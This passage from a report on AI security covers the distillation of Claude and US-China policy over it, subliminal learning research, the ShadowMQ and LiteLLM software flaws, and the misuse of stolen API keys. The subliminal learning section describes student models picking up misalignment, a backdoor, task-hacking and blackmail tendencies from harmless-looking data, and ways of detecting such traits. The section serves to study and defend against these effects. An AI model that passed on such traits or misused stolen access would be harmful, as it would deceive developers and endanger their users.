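Forwarding is a different kind of safety lapse from weak account checks or missing refusals. It harms Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own customers, and the harm would be just as serious if Moonshot had opened its Anthropic account honestly and paid full price. A company can avoid this lapse by telling customers which model answers them and who receives their data.

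It could also mislead people who test models for safety. A researcher who sent test questions to Kimi through Moonshot's service might have got some of Claude's refusals and credited them to Kimi. Testers can rule this out by running published weights on their own machines, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. But they can't do this with a closed model, so they have to trust that the company is serving the model it advertises.

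### Washington's accusations and Beijing's reply

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it, he accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing good defensive practices and exploring ways to hold the foreign entities accountable.

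Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, thought these measures were reasonable but too weak to stop the campaigns. He compared them to the US government's largely unsuccessful responses to 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft. Anthropic's largest counts are for the three months after the memorandum, so the memorandum evidently did not stop the companies.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI followed with a joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's figure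 of $5.6 million for training its V3 model, because it leaves out what the distilled data would have cost.

The advisory gives official backing to the accusations, but it isn't entirely independent of Anthropic. For example, it repeats Anthropic's claim, published in February, that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but SecureWorld points out that they offered no direct evidence that the government directed them. Reuters found documents in which Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but that isn't evidence that it encouraged companies to open accounts with stolen credit cards.

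China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. In Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also accused some American AI companies of abusing their market position by putting unfair geographic restrictions in their user agreements. It threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

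The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the American agencies agree. Its charge of double standards is less convincing, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights for others to use, so an American company that trains on their models' answers normally doesn't need a false identity to get them. The ministry called the allegations groundless but said little else about the fraudulent accounts.

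A better criticism of the American position is that it treats several kinds of misconduct as one offence. Training a model on Claude's answers against Anthropic's terms is a breach of contract, and Anthropic bears most of the direct harm. NDTV notes that distillation itself is not illegal, and Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets. Opening accounts with stolen cards and keys is fraud and hurts cardholders and companies that may have no connection with AI. Secretly forwarding customers' requests exposes their data and may break privacy law. The researchers in Shanghai distilled o1 and published their method, and nobody has accused them of fraud or of secretly forwarding customers' requests.

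These distinctions affect what governments should do. A broad ban on distillation could prohibit openly published research, and would not help a customer whose passwords Moonshot had forwarded. China may be more willing to act on a narrower complaint. NDTV reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, though they made no concrete commitments. Beijing also has its own reasons to care about forwarding, because the exposed data included material from a state-owned company and a police project.

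American AI companies are also in an awkward position to complain about distillation, because they trained their own models on text from the internet, often without asking. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that authors, artists and media organisations are suing them. Just Security replies that copyright owners can take those companies to American courts, and that the Chinese campaigns involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The comparison still weakens Anthropic's claim to control what others learn from Claude's answers, but it doesn't justify using stolen cards or secretly forwarding passwords.

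### What the defences cost honest users

Anthropic asks some customers to prove their identity, for example when it suspects that they are reselling Claude or working from a country where it isn't available. It also tries to trace groups of suspicious accounts to one organisation so it can ban them together. Identity checks make fraudulent accounts more expensive, but they also burden honest people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as journalists working under an authoritarian government. The checks also don't catch someone who uses a key stolen from a real customer.

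Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account can send in a given period, have similar drawbacks. With a limit of 100 exchanges a day per account, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. That would have made the campaign more expensive but still possible, since one reseller had more than 20,000 accounts in February. A software company whose agents send Claude hundreds of requests a day would reach the same limit by midday.

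The agencies therefore also recommend looking for unusual behaviour, such as new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. But distillers are probably a small minority of customers, so false alarms can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers. If its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers, so about two thirds of flagged accounts are innocent. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the innocent share falls to about 17%, but nearly a thousand honest customers are still flagged.

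According to SecureWorld, the agencies suggest altering the answers to suspected distillers without telling them, for instance by having the model reason less deeply. Secrecy helps because a distiller who learned of the change would open another account. But a customer flagged by mistake could appeal a ban, whereas it wouldn't know to appeal worse answers. A hospital software company might pass those answers on to doctors for months, in which case the defence against distillation would have created a new spillover.

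The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any such change. To benefit, researchers have to identify themselves in advance, but then they can no longer check what the model does for an ordinary customer. Those who don't identify themselves may measure a deliberately weakened model, because running benchmarks also involves sending thousands of similar questions. Varying the style of correct answers, which the agencies also suggest, would do less harm than making the answers worse.

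Anthropic also now gives all its customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version, which makes the output less useful as training data. Because this applies to everyone, Anthropic doesn't have to decide who is a distiller. But honest developers lose information that could help them find out why the model made a mistake, and safety researchers lose material for studying how it reaches its answers. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also restricted how new API customers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which some legitimate software may need to do.

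### Sharing intelligence between competitors

A company sees only the requests that reach its own models. In Z.AI's case, the hacking solutions came from one company's model and most of the grades came from Claude, so neither company's records showed the whole campaign. If the companies shared what they saw, they could recognise the same accounts sooner and close them together.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about distillation by April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They share some of it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three belong. But Just Security, citing Bloomberg, reports that they shared only limited information because they weren't sure what antitrust law allows. Competition authorities are wary when the largest companies in a market discuss which customers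 to refuse.

A Just Security article predicts that narrow exchanges of security information would survive a legal challenge, but that cautious company lawyers will hold them back until the government says they are legal. The government gave such an assurance for cyberattacks in 2014, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not stand in the way of sharing information about them. Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. The article's author works for an institute that has asked for the same treatment here. NSTM-4 promised to help companies coordinate, and the September advisory again called for sharing, but according to SecureWorld the agencies did not say who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have.

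Sharing warnings would also make mistakes more harmful. A customer wrongly flagged by one company can usually go to another, but a shared warning could lead that company to refuse it too. A sensible arrangement would limit the exchange to technical evidence, such as the addresses of known reseller networks, and let each company decide how to respond. It would also need a way to withdraw mistaken warnings.

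### Bills in Congress

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, has gone furthest of the bills aimed at distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April 2026. It would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign entities had carried out extraction attacks on American models and which resellers had supplied them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the attackers and consider export restrictions against them. The president could also choose to block their property.

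The assessment could be useful even if no sanctions follow, because much of the public evidence comes from companies with an interest in the outcome. The bill would also require the government to examine what role distillation plays in Chinese developers' work, which Anthropic's counts cannot show. In April, the bill's supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push to add stricter export controls to the defence bill, prompted mainly by a scandal over chip sales. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed before a new Congress meets in January 2027.

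The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan bill introduced on 22 October, is more modest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. A careful definition could separate fraud from ordinary distillation; the accusations so far have tended to conflate the two. The institute would have no fixed deadline for producing the definition.

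The administration could act without a new law by putting the accused companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American firms may export to them. It had not done so over distillation by mid-October, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). Harsher measures could also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that full blocking sanctions would raise difficult questions for firms that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Cursor, for example, built on a Moonshot model with Moonshot's permission.

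## Hidden traits passed from teacher model to student model

The companies that Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude wanted its skills, but a student model can also acquire traits that its developer never wanted, from data that show no sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their best-known experiment, they told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained only on those lists, began to name the owl as its favourite animal.

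The process that passes on a harmless fondness for owls can also pass on a tendency to give dangerous advice. A company whose model picked up this tendency could read every line of its training data and find nothing wrong.

### The number experiment

Most later studies copy the original procedure, which *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) sets out step by step. The researchers turn an ordinary model into a teacher, usually with a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) such as "You love owls". They ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers, and discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), this filter removed 23–38% of the data in the number experiments. The researchers then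 fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, called the student, on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt. Finally, they ask the student about its favourite animal in many different wordings.

The effect can be very large. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on about 25,800 answers from a cat-loving version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. The student named the cat 87% of the time with one common training method but only 3% of the time with another. In similar tests by Hu and colleagues, the untrained model named the chosen animal about 5% of the time without the teacher's system prompt and 98% of the time with it.

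Researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait, to check whether training on numbers is enough to change a model's animal preferences. Another control tests whether a few particular numbers transmit the preference. Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, which kept the same numbers but destroyed their order. The effect on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano shrank sharply.

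That result doesn't hold for every model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, made artificial sequences that matched the teacher's only in how often each number appeared. These sequences produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia, a family of small research models, but only 5–36% in OLMo, another family. A filter designed around one model's hidden signal could therefore miss another's.

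Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, meaning models with harmful tendencies. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), students trained on these teachers' numbers, computer code or written reasoning became misaligned too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that students can also acquire a backdoor and a tendency to hack in a simulated agent task. But it describes the effect as sensitive to the precise set-up, so these results show that transfer is possible, not that it is common.

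### Why copying the numbers also copies the trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain the effect. Training changes a model's weights in small steps, and each step follows a gradient, which indicates how to change the weights to reduce some error. Let θ be the student's weights and α the size of a small step. Let g_distill be the gradient of the student's error in imitating the teacher's answers, and g_trait the gradient of its error in showing the teacher's trait, L_trait. After one step of imitation, the trait error is approximately

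L_trait(θ − α·g_distill) ≈ L_trait(θ) − α·(g_trait · g_distill)

The product in the last brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly similar directions. A step that makes the student better at imitating the numbers then also brings it closer to the trait. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises the theorem: if the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, one small enough step on any teacher output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

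A toy model with two weights shows why. The model multiplies its two inputs by the weights and adds the results. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student, and learning the trait has moved the teacher's first weight to 1. Given the inputs 2 and 1, the teacher outputs 2 and the student outputs 0, so a training step to match the teacher raises both of the student's weights. Given −3 and 5, the teacher outputs −3, and the step raises the student's first weight but lowers its second. At the start, no input can lower the student's first weight, because the two models differ only in that weight. But if the student's first weight had started at 3, the student would have output 6 for the first pair, and the same training would have lowered that weight.

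The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed whole training runs in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

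The two gradients were almost unrelated, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of the steps, which was enough to pass on the trait. When the researchers removed the part of each step that was aligned with the trait, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it copied the extra outputs as well as before. This supports the theory, at least in a tiny network. Removing that part isn't a practical remedy, because calculating the trait's gradient requires knowing what the trait is. Holding the student close to its original behaviour early in training doesn't require this knowledge, but it only reduced accuracy to 49%.

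### The steering-vector explanation

The theorem doesn't cover what changes inside a language model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) attribute most of the effect to a single steering vector. A steering vector is a list of numbers that, when added to a model's internal signals, shifts its behaviour in a particular direction, such as towards liking cats.

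Researchers found that the vector describing how the system prompt changed the teacher's internal signals was closely aligned with the vector describing how training changed the student's. When they removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model made it favour the animal, and cancelling that vector in a trained student removed more than half of the behaviour.

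The explanation also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals with Qwen. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vectors never made the untrained model name the animal, and students didn't acquire a preference for it.

Different models represent the same concept in different ways, which would explain why numbers from one model usually don't pass its traits to another. In tests by Blank and colleagues, OLMo's steering vectors made it worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had generated. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related hypothesis that the teacher encodes a preference in number patterns almost as a random network would, and only a student with the same internal structure can recover the preference from them.

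Some of the paper's other conclusions have held up less well. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning under full fine-tuning, which can change all of a model's weights freely. They also thought subliminal learning required an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in Pythia with full fine-tuning and without an adaptive optimiser, and Feng and colleagues found that full fine-tuning passes on the preference strongly if the student has enough data.

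### How the training method affects transfer

The 3% result that Feng and colleagues reported came from full fine-tuning, and the 87% result came from low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources and restricts training to a few directions of change. Surprisingly, the restricted student picked up more of the preference. Penalties that kept the student close to its original weights also strengthened the transfer. Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple changes, and that a preference for cats is a simple change that helps to account for thousands of number lists at once. With 500,000 different examples, students acquired the preference strongly under every method tested.

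The same dataset can therefore be harmless to one company but harmful to another. A supplier might truthfully report that training on its data left its own model unchanged, while a customer who uses low-rank adaptation to save money finds that the same data changes its model significantly.

Askin and colleagues compared three ways of learning from a misaligned teacher, using models with 7 to 14 billion weights. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student trains on the teacher's answers. In off-policy distillation, the student also learns the probability the teacher gave each possible next word. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. All the prompts were harmless, and the student started from the same aligned model that the researchers had corrupted to make the teacher.

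Misalignment passed from teacher to student under all three methods, about as strongly in on-policy distillation as in off-policy distillation, and less strongly in ordinary fine-tuning. In on-policy distillation, the student never trains on text the teacher wrote, so there is no teacher text to inspect.

The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most. If the researchers had corrupted the teacher with bad medical tutoring, the student would tend to misbehave more when tutoring in finance than when summarising a medical text. A company that finds a fault in a teacher should therefore test the student on the same kind of task, not just the same subject.

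### Exceptions to the shared-base condition

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found no transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different base models. Later work has found exceptions, mostly weak ones. Tang and colleagues searched most widely, varying what the teacher and student had in common. For some of their results from training on number lists, the table shows how many students favoured the chosen animal more than every control student did, and the median increase in the animal's probability among those students.

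| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of training text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of two sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require a shared model, but a shared model makes it much easier. The cases of transfer without one are also limited evidence about commercial models. Most of the detailed tests used a model with 160 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's language ability had declined.

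On-policy distillation is a more serious exception. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage when the teacher and student were identical models, and a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. But in this kind of training, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every word, including "bear", even if neither model writes it. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely words, removing the animal names greatly reduced the transfer, and almost none remained between two sizes of Pythia. On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone can get these from an open-weight model, but a closed model's API may not provide them in full.

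Traits also pass between unrelated models through ordinary text. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) had one of Alibaba's Qwen models answer 20,000 general prompts and trained Meta's Llama 3.2 on the answers. An automatic filter found only four items that touched on topics sensitive in China, and he removed them. When he asked the student about such topics, it denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% for Llama without this training.

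This may not be subliminal learning in the strict sense, because ordinary prose can contain clues that a filter misses. For example, a text that never mentions the United Kingdom can still mention rain and fish and chips. Conmy notes that more general political content may explain his result. But whatever the mechanism, a developer who relied on the filter would have the same problem.

### Why open weights make a shared base more likely

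Two companies would rarely share a base model if each trained its own from scratch. Open weights make shared bases much more common, because many companies adapt the same few models, such as Qwen.

Suppose a bank and an insurer each fine-tune the same Qwen model, and the bank's version learns to hide fees from customers. The insurer buys 50,000 practice conversations that the bank's model wrote about password resets, checks them and finds nothing wrong. If the insurer trains its model on them, that model could start hiding fees too, because the two models share a base, even though the companies never exchanged weights.

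Fine-tuning would make the bank's and insurer's models differ from each other, and it isn't clear how far two models can diverge before transfer becomes weak. Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors still helped with prediction across two versions of OLMo 3, which suggests that closely related models remain compatible. But two models named Qwen may not share a base, because Alibaba has trained several generations of Qwen.

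The condition is much less likely to hold when other companies distill Claude, because they have no legitimate way to start from Claude's weights. If Claude's unwanted traits reached Moonshot's or Alibaba's models, ordinary text would be a more plausible route than hidden patterns in numbers.

No case of subliminal learning between two companies appears to have been publicly documented. All the results above come from experiments in which researchers chose the trait and controlled the data. The nearest example to commercial practice comes from training pipelines where models learned to cheat on their tasks. Askin and colleagues cite a study in which removing the cheating episodes from the data did not remove the misalignment that followed.

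The lack of cases is only weak reassurance. To prove one, an investigator would need the teacher's data, both models' histories and a second student trained without that data. Companies rarely give outsiders any of these, and most wouldn't think to look for a case.

### Looking for a trait nobody has named

Testing a student model for a preference for owls is easy if someone already suspects it, but a company that buys data usually doesn't know which traits to test for. Researchers tried several ways to address this problem in 2026.

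Hu and colleagues developed SALVE, a method for checking data before training a student on it. It searches for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the given answers, then has the model express that prompt in words. In 18 of 20 attempts, the resulting prompt named the teacher's favourite animal. The best rival method succeeded in 7, and most did not succeed in any. SALVE sometimes identified the animal even when ordinary training on the data had not given the student the preference, so it can reveal a trait that appears only under another training method. It was less reliable when the researchers had created the trait with a steering vector instead of a prompt.

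Egan and colleagues compare changes in weights instead. They have one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and train a fresh copy of the base model on each. The tasks require different skills, but the trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. The researchers calculate the most consistent direction and exaggerate it until the model begins to mention, for example, the animal in unrelated answers. In their tests, removing that direction suppressed the preferences with almost no loss of performance. But the calculation always produces a direction, whether or not a trait exists, so somebody still has to interpret it. The method also requires varied datasets from the same teacher, which a company that has bought only one dataset won't have.

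If a company has only the finished student, its chance of finding a hidden trait depends on the kind of trait. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), an automated audit separated students with a trait tied to particular words from trait-free students almost perfectly. It failed to detect, identify or block a trait that was a general behaviour. This is discouraging because developers have more reason to fear general behaviours such as deception than a favourite word, and the other two methods also succeeded mostly with simple preferences.

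### What a developer can do

A developer can choose a teacher and a student with different base models. On present evidence, this prevents most transfer of traits through data such as number lists. It takes little extra effort if the developer decides before training, but changing the base model later means repeating the training. Developers also have a reason not to do this, because distillation often works better when the student starts from weights derived from the teacher's. Using different base models would also not have protected Conmy's Llama from Qwen's answers.

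Changing the training data can reduce traits that pass through ordinary text, but both fixes described here relied on someone knowing which trait to fix. In another of Conmy's experiments, an Nvidia model trained on answers from Google's Gemma 4 attempted blackmail in 26% of simulated tests, up from about 5%. Deleting the role-playing prompts from the data made no difference, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's cut the rate to 8.7%. Adding 660 honest answers about China to the data for the student that denied facts about the country reduced its denials to about 5%.

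Records of where synthetic data came from are useful even when nobody knows of a hidden trait. Each dataset's record should name the exact version of the teacher and its base model, the system prompt, the filters, and any other model that rewrote the answers. With such a record, the insurer in the example could have seen that the bank's model and its own had the same base model, and asked for a different teacher. If the bank discovered the fault a year later, it could warn everyone who had bought the data.

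A record of where training data came from doesn't reveal a hidden trait, and it is only as reliable as the people who keep it. A company that collects a rival's answers through fraudulent accounts has a strong reason to leave the source out. Watermarks, which are hidden patterns that a model adds to its output, could help where records are missing. Xie and Hu describe proposals to use them to identify and filter out synthetic data. But the model has to add the watermark when it generates the text, and paraphrasing may weaken it.

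Testing the teacher is the most direct precaution. A developer that finds a harmful tendency can reject the teacher before collecting any data from it, which is safer than trying to clean the data afterwards. But a teacher can pass ordinary tests while carrying a backdoor, and its test scores don't fully predict what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues trained some teachers on documents that stated a preference for bears at the beginning, and others on documents that stated it at the end. Both groups acquired about the same preference, but the teachers trained on documents that stated it at the beginning passed on much less of it. A careful buyer would therefore also ask how the supplier had trained the teacher, and would test the student before and after training it on the data.

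Misalignment in the student may be reversible. In experiments by Askin and colleagues, further training on good examples from almost any subject and task restored alignment, as did distillation from an aligned teacher. Once a developer notices the misalignment, it can try either method without identifying the exact source.

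## Copied code, compromised packages and stolen access keys

AI developers that share no models or training data often still use the same free programs to serve models to customers and to connect to other companies' APIs. A well-behaved model offers little protection if an intruder can get in through one of these programs and read customers' data or steal passwords.

### ShadowMQ: the same unsafe code in several projects

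A company that hosts a model runs it with an inference server, a program that receives requests and spreads the work across many chips. Its parts often exchange data in pickle, a convenient format built into the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as data, and the computer that opens the file carries them out. A stranger who can send files to the server could therefore make it run harmful instructions.

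In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Llama Stack, Meta's software for building on its Llama models, accepted pickle data over a network without checking who sent it. According to GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), an entry in a public database of software flaws, Meta replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data. Oligo then found nearly identical code in five other projects and named the pattern ShadowMQ.

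| Project | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Left its old engine unrepaired; newer default engine unaffected |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on incoming data, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete repairs as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | No repair as of November 2025 |

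The published evidence of copying starts with vLLM, although The Hacker News (2025) traced the problem back to Meta's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo Security found Meta's flaw first, but it doesn't show that vLLM's or Nvidia's programmers copied Meta's code. They could have made the same mistake independently, since the documentation rarely warns about it.

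Oligo Security also describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but MITRE's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), the official record, states that the maintainers decided not to fix it. The old engine was already off by default, the repair would have been invasive, and the flaw affected only users who split a model across several computers. The maintainers advised those users to keep the computers on a secure network. Oligo Security reports that the US National Vulnerability Database rated Nvidia's flaw 9.3 out of 10, but vuln.today's *CVE-2025-23254* gives that database's score as 8.8, and an attacker would first need local access to the server. Oligo Security sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to stress their severity.

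Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. ZeroMQ is the messaging software that all these projects used, but many unrelated programs use it too, so far fewer AI servers may have been vulnerable. Oligo demonstrated working attacks, but in May 2025 the official record for vLLM listed no known exploitation. ShadowMQ is therefore good evidence that a weakness spread, but not that it caused harm.

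SGLang's problems lasted longest. Its published list of users includes xAI, Google Cloud and Cursor. In March 2026, Orca Security reported more flaws of the same kind in SGLang and said its maintainers had not answered attempts to warn them. CERT/CC, a US centre that helps researchers report flaws to software makers, later recorded that version 0.5.10 fixed them. CERT/CC told the maintainers about another batch of flaws on 2 April and had received no reply when it published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) on 18 May. In July, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another pickle flaw. By then the maintainers had started to replace pickle, but SGLang still used it by default.

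Copying makes flaws like these harder to fix. A project that installs another's code as a package can get a fix by updating the package, but if it has pasted the code into its own files, someone has to notice the flaw there and fix it again.

### How attackers got into LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a free gateway that lets an application use models from many providers through one connection. Developers install it 15–20 million times a week from PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages. It often runs on machines that hold keys for several AI services, which makes it a valuable target.

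The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its software. Akamai reports that the hacking group TeamPCP stole an access token from the Trivy project and used it three weeks later, on 19 March 2026. The group attached malicious code to 76 of the 77 version labels of a tool that runs Trivy automatically. LiteLLM's build system, which prepares and publishes new versions, then ran a compromised copy of Trivy.

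Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's build system didn't specify which version of Trivy to use. The system also ran every step in a shared environment that held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM. They believe the altered Trivy scanner gave the attackers access to those passwords. So LiteLLM was a victim of Trivy's lapse, but its own weak controls let the attackers reach its users.

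At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers published a malicious version of LiteLLM, and another soon afterwards. Both collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The second was worse because it could run whenever somebody started Python, even if no application used LiteLLM, according to The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion where users were trying to warn one another.

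LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes, including an hour and 19 minutes before anyone reported the malware. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the site and quarantined the files. LiteLLM itself urged people to check any installation made before 16:00, by which time the files had been deleted.

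Users downloaded the malicious versions of LiteLLM more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates from the usual rate of installation that 40–50% of installations were set to fetch the newest version automatically. The number of victims is much harder to estimate, because one company's build system may install the same package many times a day. Some victims may not have known they used LiteLLM, since other packages install it as a component.

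The CyberSec Guru reports that in August the security firm CloudSEK analysed about 434,000 stolen files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. A file linked to an organisation suggests that its data may have been exposed, but does not show that anyone later broke into its systems. However, keys copied in March would still work in August unless their owners had cancelled them, and deleting LiteLLM would not have cancelled them.

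### Mercor and its customers

Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data, confirmed that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Nolan (2026) in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. The Next Web (2026) reports that this included the company's source code and about three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. It says the breach may have exposed the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. These details come from court filings and the hackers. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor had not confirmed the full scope of the theft.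 Nolan also found it unclear how Lapsus$ got the data, so the link to LiteLLM is plausible but not proven for all of it.

Meta paused its work with Mercor. OpenAI continued its projects but investigated whether its proprietary training data had leaked. Unconfirmed reports suggested that the stolen files included customers' datasets and information about secret AI projects. Three competitors had used the same supplier, so one break-in could expose confidential work from all of them, however well they protected their own systems.

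Mercor's contractors had even less control, and probably few of them had heard of LiteLLM or the scanner it used. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven class actions, which allege that the breach exposed contractors' facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims.

Mercor lost Meta's business because of the breach, but the company may not have suffered much commercially. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reports that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion. If investors are this forgiving, suppliers have less reason to spend on security than their customers might hope.

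### Three weeks of attacks with a stolen API key

An API key works like a password, and its owner pays for any use of it, so a thief who uses one looks like an established customer.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. The criminals obtained a company's AI keys through its business-software suppliers. For about three weeks they used one of the keys to break into a French retail chain, probe a digital-identity platform and continue an attack on a non-profit. One of them also used the key to work on a website that sold stolen payment-card details.

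The retail chain may have had no connection with the key's owner or with the supplier that lost it. Anthropic stresses that the thieves took keys from its customers' systems and never broke into its own. Even so, Anthropic hosted the model and could look for misuse, and the key's owner could have noticed unexpected charges. Neither seems to have recognised the problem quickly, since it lasted three weeks, although misuse is hard to spot when a busy company's legitimate requests come through the same key. The public evidence comes from Anthropic, which doesn't name the victims.

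A French-speaking hacktivist also ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys. Another attacker took several providers' keys from an AI vendor's testing system, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. This attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Other criminals have stolen keys through companies' LiteLLM gateways, which are attractive targets because each may hold keys for several providers.

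### Which precautions would have worked

The table compares how much the usual remedies would have helped in each case. A component inventory lists all the software in a product. Pinning a component fixes the exact version that a system installs. A digital signature lets users check who published a file and whether anyone has changed it.

| Remedy | ShadowMQ | LiteLLM | Stolen API key |
|---|---|---|---|
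| Component inventory | Only if it recorded copied files | Faster clean-up, but no prevention | No |
| Pinned versions | No, and could delay repairs | Yes, if pinned to a clean version | No |
| Signed versions | No | Yes, if users checked the signatures | No |
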